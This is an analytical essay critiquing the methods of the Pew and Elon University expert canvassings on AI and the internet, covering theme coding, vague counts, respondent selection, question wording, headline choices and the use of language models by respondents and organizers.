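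Deciding which argument an essay makes is harder than telling gibberish from a real answer, so a closer comparison is Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Find Meaning in Life*. In that study, 4,492 people described what made their lives fulfilling, in answers averaging 41 words. The researchers defined each possible theme, had two coders read at least 100 answers per theme, and aimed for 95% confidence that the coders' agreement (kappa) was above 0.70. They reworked or dropped themes that fell short and ended up with 30. In another project, Pew needed four rounds of testing and revision before other coders could apply a codebook consistently.

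Smith and colleagues name the three people who analyzed the jobs essays. Their account of the method covers recruitment, the questions and the respondents' backgrounds, but mentions no codebook, division of the coding or measure of agreement between coders. Their report dates from 2014, before the other Pew projects, but the later canvassing reports are not much more informative. The method page of Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020) omits the same details, and in the main text Pew explains only that the themes came from "an analysis of the experts' comments". The method page of *As AI Spreads* (2023), also from Pew, doesn't describe the sorting either.

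The second report from the 2019 round, Pew Research Center's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy*, is more open about these limits. The organizers called their lists of expected reforms "a catalog – not a consensus" and said they had often put a long answer on several subjects into a single section for coherence. The length of a section therefore doesn't show how many people raised the subject.

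The lists of arguments are still useful. One careful reader can compile a good list without calculating a coefficient of agreement between coders, and Elon also put the complete answers from this round online. Codebooks and second coders become necessary when a report includes claims about how common an argument was.

### What "many" can mean without a count

Smith and colleagues wrote that the "largest number" of the people who answered no relied on history. If each of the 986 people who answered no made exactly one of the five arguments, the largest group could have had anywhere from 198 members, a fifth of those who answered no and a tenth of all respondents, to more than 900. The minimum would be lower if some people wrote nothing or made an argument that isn't on the list.

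The word "many" is vaguer. Smith and colleagues wrote that "many" of the 910 who answered yes feared vast increases in inequality, which could mean 100 people or 800. They also reported "near-universal agreement" that AI and robotics would make huge advances in the coming decade. But they credited one of their five arguments, that the technology would not advance enough to affect the job market substantially, to "another group of experts" without saying how large the group was.

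Sometimes such a phrase is based on a number. The "large share" of experts who worried about democracy in the second report from 2019 was the 49% who chose that option in the fixed question. The same report lists the "most commonly mentioned" areas of reform, which implies that somebody counted or at least estimated, but it gives no totals. Readers have to work out for themselves whether a phrase is based on a number.

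Even exact counts would show only how many people mentioned a topic. A respondent who wrote two sentences about truck drivers and nothing about inequality may have been just as worried about inequality as anyone else. Pew's study of meaning in life asked a randomly chosen half of its participants for more detail, and they wrote 12 more words on average, which gave them room to mention more themes. The essays on jobs ranged from a line to several paragraphs, and the organizers had asked about social consequences.

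### Whether the respondents were the right experts

In August 2014 the journalist Erik Sofge attacked the report in his Popular Science article *Sex Bots, Robo-Maids, and other Sci-Fi Myths of the Coming Robot Economy*. He called the responses "pure techno-divination" and based his criticism on one of them, by Stowe Boyd, a researcher at the technology analysis firm GigaOM. Boyd had predicted that by 2025 teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas, robotic vehicles would raise food even on small urban farms, and robotic sex partners would be commonplace.

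Sofge mainly objected that people who know a lot about technology don't necessarily know about robots. A pizza delivery robot would have to navigate the unstructured world, cost less than employing a teenager and, if it flew, get approval from aviation regulators. He extended the complaint to economists. Boyd had cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that automation could affect up to half of all jobs, and Sofge thought they had read far too much into simple household machines. He noted that the Roomba vacuum cleaner had sold about 10 million units in 12 years without putting millions of cleaners out of work.

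Frank Tobe, publisher of The Robot Report, endorsed Sofge's article in Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks* (2014). He put "experts" in quotation marks but added no evidence. "Debunks" is too strong, because Sofge didn't discuss the invitations, the yes-or-no question or the sorting of the essays, and Boyd was the only respondent he named. Other respondents in the report shared Sofge's doubts. Jari Arkko, chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force, thought some of the technologies would take a long time to deploy at scale, and the writer Doc Searls thought 2025 was probably too early for large numbers of self-driving cars.

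Still, Sofge raised a fair question about who the respondents were. The published breakdown can't answer it, because the organizers asked for each person's "primary area of Internet interest" and not for an occupation or a field of research:

| Primary area of internet interest | Share |
|---|---|
| Research scientist | 19% |
| Author, editor or journalist | 10% |
| Entrepreneur or business leader | 9% |
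| Technology developer or administrator | 8% |
| Advocate or activist user | 8% |
| Futurist or consultant | 7% |
| Legislator, politician or lawyer | 2% |
| Pioneer or originator | 2% |
| Other | 33% |

A roboticist or a sociologist who studied online forums could be in several of these groups. Fortune described the respondents as including research scientists from the technology industry, business leaders and technology developers. Those three categories add up to 36%, only slightly more than "other", and the breakdown does not show that the scientists worked in industry. The figures may not fit the jobs question exactly, because Rainie and Anderson (2014) gave the same shares for all 2,551 people who took part in the round in *The internet's turbulent next decade*.

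The way participants were recruited makes Sofge's suspicion plausible. Pew Research Center said the organizers had identified experts by looking for people "widely quoted as technology builders and analysts" and people who had made insightful predictions in earlier rounds. Being widely quoted indicates prominence, and nobody could yet know whether predictions about 2020 were right. The explanation also covers only one of the three groups the organizers approached. The other two were email lists, such as those of the Association of Internet Researchers and the American Political Science Association, and the general mailing list of Pew's internet project. None of the lists they named was for roboticists or labor economists.

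The organizers' usual reminder that a canvassing is not a representative survey doesn't answer Sofge's objection, because even a random sample of internet analysts would not include people from other fields.

Asking only roboticists would not have solved the problem. The question was about software as well as robots, and Sofge himself stressed that "machines are not apps". It also covered job creation, which depends on prices, demand and new businesses. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, probably knew more about that than most roboticists. No single profession covers the whole question, which is a reason to survey a mixed group, but the organizers would have had to report the vote by field for readers to benefit from the mix.

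### Why the 2025 question still has no score

The deadline has passed, but we can't say which side was right. The question as written has no definite answer, and several respondents saw why.

| Term | What the question leaves open | Relevant remark by a respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced | Whether shorter hours count | Varian expected less work but as many jobs, because the working week would shrink |
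| Created | Whether to include jobs far removed from the machines | A Princeton computer scientist expected the new jobs to be diffuse and hard to trace to robots |
| Where | Which country, or the whole world | Niels Ole Finnemann, a Danish professor, thought new jobs might appear "in other places" |
| Caused by what | How to separate AI from everything else | Marjory Blumenthal, a policy analyst, recalled that the oil price rises of the 1970s could dwarf the effects of technology |

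The question also has no starting date, so it is unclear whether the count should include factory robots from the 1980s. And it is unclear whether an ordinary website that replaces a travel agent is an "AI application".

The cause is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose a country had 100 million jobs in 2014 and 104 million at the end of 2025. If it would have had 105 million without AI and robots, they displaced a million more jobs than they created, and the answer is yes. If it would have had 103 million, the answer is no. The employment figures are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without AI and robots.

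Economists often avoid this problem by comparing occupations where AI can do much of the work with occupations where it can't. Such comparisons are valuable, but they answer a different question. Suppose each group employs 50 million people, and a million people lose jobs in the group exposed to AI and all find work in the other. The exposed group would then be about 4% smaller than the other, 49 million against 51 million, and a study could report a real and painful gap. But the total number of jobs wouldn't have changed, so the correct answer to the 2014 question would be no.

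To judge which side of the vote was right, someone would have to choose a country, a starting date, a definition of a job and an estimate of employment without AI. Reasonable people could choose differently and reach opposite conclusions. Anderson and Rainie could have made these choices in 2013, when nobody knew which side the choices would favor.

Some predictions in the essays are much easier to check. Cerf expected people to hold conversations with computers by 2025 and Google search to become more like a dialogue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT had made both familiar by then. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University wrote that people would be surprised by how limited AI was. Smith and colleagues quoted both men in support of the answer "no". If that turns out to be right, Glassman and Cerf will count as equally correct when judged by the vote, even though they expected very different machines.

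## The canvassings of 2022 to 2026: new answer options, a new invitation list and language models

In three recent canvassings, the organizers asked how AI would affect people themselves. The 2022 round was about human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions. The round in the winter of 2024-25 was about "being human in 2035", and the one a year later was about resilience, or how well people would cope with AI. Between these rounds, the organizers changed the answer options and replaced much of the invitation list.

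The figures below come from the methods pages of Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, and from the two published versions of the resilience study.

| | 2022 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | More than 10,000 | More than 2,000 | More than 4,000 |
| Answered at least one question | 540 | 301 | 386 |
| Wrote an explanation or essay | 342 | 191 | 249 or 251 |
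| In North America, among those who gave a location | 73% | 64% | 62% |

The methods pages describe more than location for only one of the three groups, the 2022 group. Of the 321 people in it who answered a question about gender, 75% were men. Professors and teachers made up 37% of those who named a main area of interest, futurists or consultants 15%, research scientists 15% and technology developers or administrators 7%. Pew gives 342 as both the number who explained their vote and the number who named an area of interest, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

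### Yes or no in 2022

The 2022 question was whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and 56% said no. Someone who expected people to stay in control, but only with a lot of effort, should also have said no, because of the word "easily".

The 44% who said yes are a mixed group too. Anderson and Rainie (2023) listed three common themes in this group's explanations, and one was that the future would bring both more and less human agency. People who held this middle position had no middle option to choose. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, said the organizers had left out the more interesting question of whether control by machines would be good for people.

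The report's main text and methods page also describe the yes vote differently. In the main text, respondents on both sides "agreed with the statement" they had chosen. On the methods page, Pew wrote that 56% "selected" the no answer, while 44% "hope or expect" the yes answer. As in the 2009-10 round, some yes votes may express a hope rather than an expectation, in which case fewer than 44% expected people to be in control.

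### What half the respondents did with a middle option

In the 2024-25 round, the organizers asked how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade and offered five answers. Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure. Another 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, 16% mostly for the better and 6% little or no change, and 5% didn't know.

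The published numbers don't show whether pessimism fell in the two and a half years after the 2022 canvassing. The pessimists' share went from 56% to 23%, but in 2025, 61% of respondents chose an answer that was neither "better" nor "worse". If they had had to pick one of those two, the pessimists' share could have been anywhere from 23% to 84%. If they had split in the same proportions as the other respondents, it would have been 59%, slightly higher than in 2022.

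The questions also differ. The closest match to the 2022 question is "individual agency", an item in a list of twelve human traits and capacities. On that item, 44% of the 2025 respondents expected more harm than good and 29% expected more good than harm. The item is about the direction of change, whereas the 2022 question was about where people would end up. Someone who controls 90% of their decisions today and 70% in 2035 would have lost agency but would still control most of their decisions.

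The organizers could have tested how much the wording matters by randomly giving half of the respondents one version of a question and half another. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this in a survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some participants for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by given years. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but the 50% point was 17 years away with the first and 34 years away with the second.

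Elon's own polling shows how leaving out middle answers can exaggerate the difference between experts and the public. In May 2026 the center made Americans choose between two opposed statements (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The statement that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose was chosen by 64%, and the statement that it would help people find greater purpose by 36%. Only 39% of the experts of early 2025 expected AI to do more harm than good to identity, meaning and purpose. The public therefore looks far more worried, but the experts had three other answers besides harm and good. Among the experts who chose harm or good, 68% chose harm. When the pollsters asked the same Americans how confident they were that people would keep their motivation and purpose, only 46% said they were not confident, while 15% said they were.

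### Choosing the headline

When a round has several questions, the organizers also choose which result to put first. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) opens with the amount of change, with 61% of respondents expecting it to be considerable or dramatic. That question did not measure whether they expected the change to be good. Elon University's news release, *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, presented the change as worrying. The results for the list of twelve traits support this, since more respondents expected harm than benefit on nine of them. But a release headed "Half of experts expect AI to change people for better and worse equally" would have been just as accurate.

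The summary in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) is harder to defend. It puts the result on coping under the label "Resilience worries" and begins with the 45% who thought most people would be only a little resilient or not at all. The topline shows that 53% thought most people would be somewhat or very resilient, but the summary puts this larger group second and describes it as "about half".

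According to the summary, the "vast majority" of respondents also called for a highly coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the fixed questions in the topline covered this, so the claim must come from the essays. Only 251 of the 386 respondents (65%) wrote anything, and the organizers counted a little over 200 whose answers addressed the prompt. Even if all of these people wanted such an infrastructure, they would be a bare majority of respondents. The claim may well be true of those who wrote long essays.

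Some numbers in the summary don't match the topline either. The summary reports that 33% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's role in their lives, but the two matching answers in the topline add up to 31%, and rounding can't account for the difference. It also reports that 13% expected AI's role to grow significantly in 20 to 30 years, but the answer they chose was 10 to 20 years.

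### A different set of people

The invitation list shrank from more than 10,000 names in 2022 to just over 2,000 at the end of 2024, after Elon and Pew had parted. The Imagining the Digital Future Center doesn't explain the drop, but the 2022 list included people gathered by both organizations, while the later one consisted of people Elon had identified. More than 1,000 of the names on the later list were added in the last four months of 2024. A year later the list had doubled, with 2,000 names added by the center in the second half of 2025. If the older half was roughly the previous year's list, only about a quarter of the people invited to the resilience round had been on the list before September 2024.

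A list that began with people who made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s is a poor way to find those who know most about AI. The newer invitations went to AI executives, researchers and critics, as well as scholars of resilience. This change partly addresses the old complaint that the canvassings asked internet analysts about fields outside their own.

Changing who is invited makes rounds harder to compare, even when the question stays the same. Suppose half of the respondents in one round expect a certain harm. In the next round, half of the respondents are veterans, who still split evenly, and half are newcomers, of whom 70% expect the harm. The total rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. Choosing people by subject can have a similar effect on the essays, since scholars who have spent their careers on resilience are presumably more likely than most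 to think societies should invest in it.

The organizers could separate the two effects by publishing the answers of returning and new respondents side by side, much as they did for their longtime experts in 2010. Grace, Stewart and colleagues faced the same problem when they expanded their survey from authors at two AI conferences to authors at six conferences and journals. They found that people who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the whole group. This makes it more credible that researchers had changed their minds when the survey's forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year.

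### Language models in the essays

The 2022 respondents wrote their explanations before the release of ChatGPT. By the winter of 2025-26, anyone could use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft an essay on human resilience in seconds. The organizers therefore asked respondents whether they had used one, a question that does not appear in the 2024-25 topline. Of the 197 essay writers who answered, 74% said they had used no LLM help, 19% said they had used some and 7% said it had made a significant difference.

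That makes about 51 people who used a model. Another 50 or so wrote something but didn't answer the question. The share for all writers is about 20% if none of these people used a model and about 42% if all of them did. The answers are also self-reports. The organizers made heavy use easier to admit by describing it as "enhancing my honest, personal response", but people a university had invited as experts still had some reason to understate it.

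Readers take agreement among the essays as a sign that many people reached the same view separately. A single round of questions no longer guarantees independent answers, because writers can consult the same chatbot. If twenty of them ask it what threatens human resilience and it gives them all much the same list, some of the agreement among their essays comes from the chatbot.

### Language models in the sorting

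Anderson and Rainie themselves also used LLMs to suggest themes in more than 300 pages of answers and to help organize the essays. They say they made all the choices, and that the models "made no substantial contributions" but were somewhat helpful in sparking their thinking. At the front of the full report, they give the models a little more credit, saying they helped "identify broad themes". They don't name the models they used for this, give the prompts, or say whether they read the essays before seeing the suggestions. The order matters because someone who starts with a list of themes may find it hard to see others.

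Tests of AI coding give some reason for caution. In *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*, the polling firm Langer Research asked Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, to sort 1,166 answers about what was going well in Texas public schools into 45 categories that the firm's analysts had used. For 71% of the answers, at least one of the model's codes differed from the analysts'. The model put the answer "sports" under food and nourishment, for example. This was a strict standard, and the firm gave the model only the names of the categories, without descriptions or examples. It also tested only one model, in the summer of 2025, and later ones may do much better.

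Results vary considerably with the task. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) compared three models on German answers about why people take part in surveys, and concluded that success depends on the model, the prompt, the topic and possibly the language. It contrasts its results with those of earlier British work, in which models given a full coding scheme with examples sorted answers about the country's most important problem much better than older software did.

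Langer Research's other test is closer to how Anderson and Rainie say they used the models, because it required the model to generate its own categories rather than assign codes to short answers. The model produced 21 categories, against the analysts' 45, and merged some distinct ideas, such as parent involvement and wider community involvement. With one minor exception, its list contained nothing the analysts had missed. This fits Anderson and Rainie's remark that the models contributed little, and suggests that the more likely problem is themes that are too broad.

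The chapter on human agency in the 2026 report may be an example. It includes an essay by David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thinks reducing the risk of human extinction should come before everything else, and one by Mikhail Samin, who expects people to "stop existing". Extinction has no chapter of its own and is not among the eight major issues in the summary. The authors may have made that decision without a model's help, but readers can't tell because the disclosure doesn't connect the models' suggestions to particular headings.

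*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) shows that more detailed disclosure is possible. The researchers had three models code students' answers independently from written codebooks and published the code they used. The models assigned identical sets of codes to 58.9% of the answers. The researchers noted that even perfect agreement among the models would show only that the coding was reliable, not that a human reader would have agreed with it.

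### The question that went missing

The resilience questionnaire also included an eight-part question about how many people would master skills such as emotional steadiness, digital literacy and "moral courage". The center printed the question but not the results, explaining that the essays covered the open-ended question broadly and did not address these eight dimensions.

That is a weak reason to leave out answers to a fixed question, because they are meaningful without essays. A year earlier, the center had published all the results for its twelve traits and organized much of the report around them. The eight answers would have shown whether respondents thought people would cope better with, say, changing careers than with misinformation.

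To their credit, the organizers disclosed the omission and acknowledged that the eight-part question might have been on respondents' minds as they wrote. The question described autonomy, independent judgment, human connection and adapting to new work as things people must protect or develop. All four subjects have their own chapters in the report, and some of that emphasis may have come from the questionnaire, as with the 2018 prompt.

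### Surveys that begin with a list

Other researchers have surveyed AI experts by first defining who counts as one. Because there was no ready-made list of AI experts in the United States, the researchers for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* made one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found 8,377 people and email addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 took part. Pew sent three reminders and, after an experiment with payment, offered a $25 gift card.

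The response rate was about 13%, no better than the canvassings' best. Their rates were at most about 5% in 2022, 15% in 2024-25 and 10% in 2025-26. Pew did gain a rule that other people can inspect, criticize and reuse. It still said that the results represented only the experts who responded, and it did not weight the results because nobody knows the true makeup of the field. Oddly, Pew reported a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points, even though it invited everyone on the list it could reach.

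A list also makes it possible to study the people who don't reply. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 21% responded. They looked up public information on 399 randomly chosen people who hadn't responded and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

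This match is more reassuring if those traits are related to people's opinions. Citations and seniority did not predict when respondents expected machines to surpass humans, so a match on those is little evidence that the researchers who didn't reply agreed with those who did. The match on country of origin is more valuable, because respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. As Grace and colleagues acknowledged, the two groups could still have differed in ways they didn't measure. They also tried to prevent such differences by leaving the subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views on it would have no special reason to reply. That is hardly possible in a canvassing that invites people to write a thousand words on the subject.

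How a study defines experts can affect how optimistic its results are. eWeek reported that in Pew's late 2024 survey, 47% of the AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. A few months later, 16% of the canvassing's respondents expected AI to change people mostly for the better and 23% mostly for the worse. The questions were different, so the choice of experts alone can't explain the contrast, but news stories could have attributed either result to "experts".

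Conference authors are an obvious group to ask how quickly AI will improve, though Grace, Stewart and colleagues cautioned that their participants were experts in AI, not in forecasting. It is less obvious that they would know how people will cope with it. Pew broadened its group somewhat by including conferences on business, ethics and government, but it left out everyone who hadn't published or spoken at one of the 21 events. The canvassings included people whom a survey of machine learning authors would mostly have missed. Participants in 2022 included the head of Privacy International, a strategist at The Associated Press and a disaster-risk official at the United Nations, and in 2026 a pastoral counselor and a documentary filmmaker wrote essays.

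The canvassings could keep this breadth and also adopt the comparison with nonrespondents. The center's figures for 2024-25 already allow one such comparison. About 38% of the people invited were outside North America, as were about 37% of the respondents who gave a location, so respondents resembled the invitation list at least in geography. The center chose its invitees for their work, so it could make the same comparison by profession.
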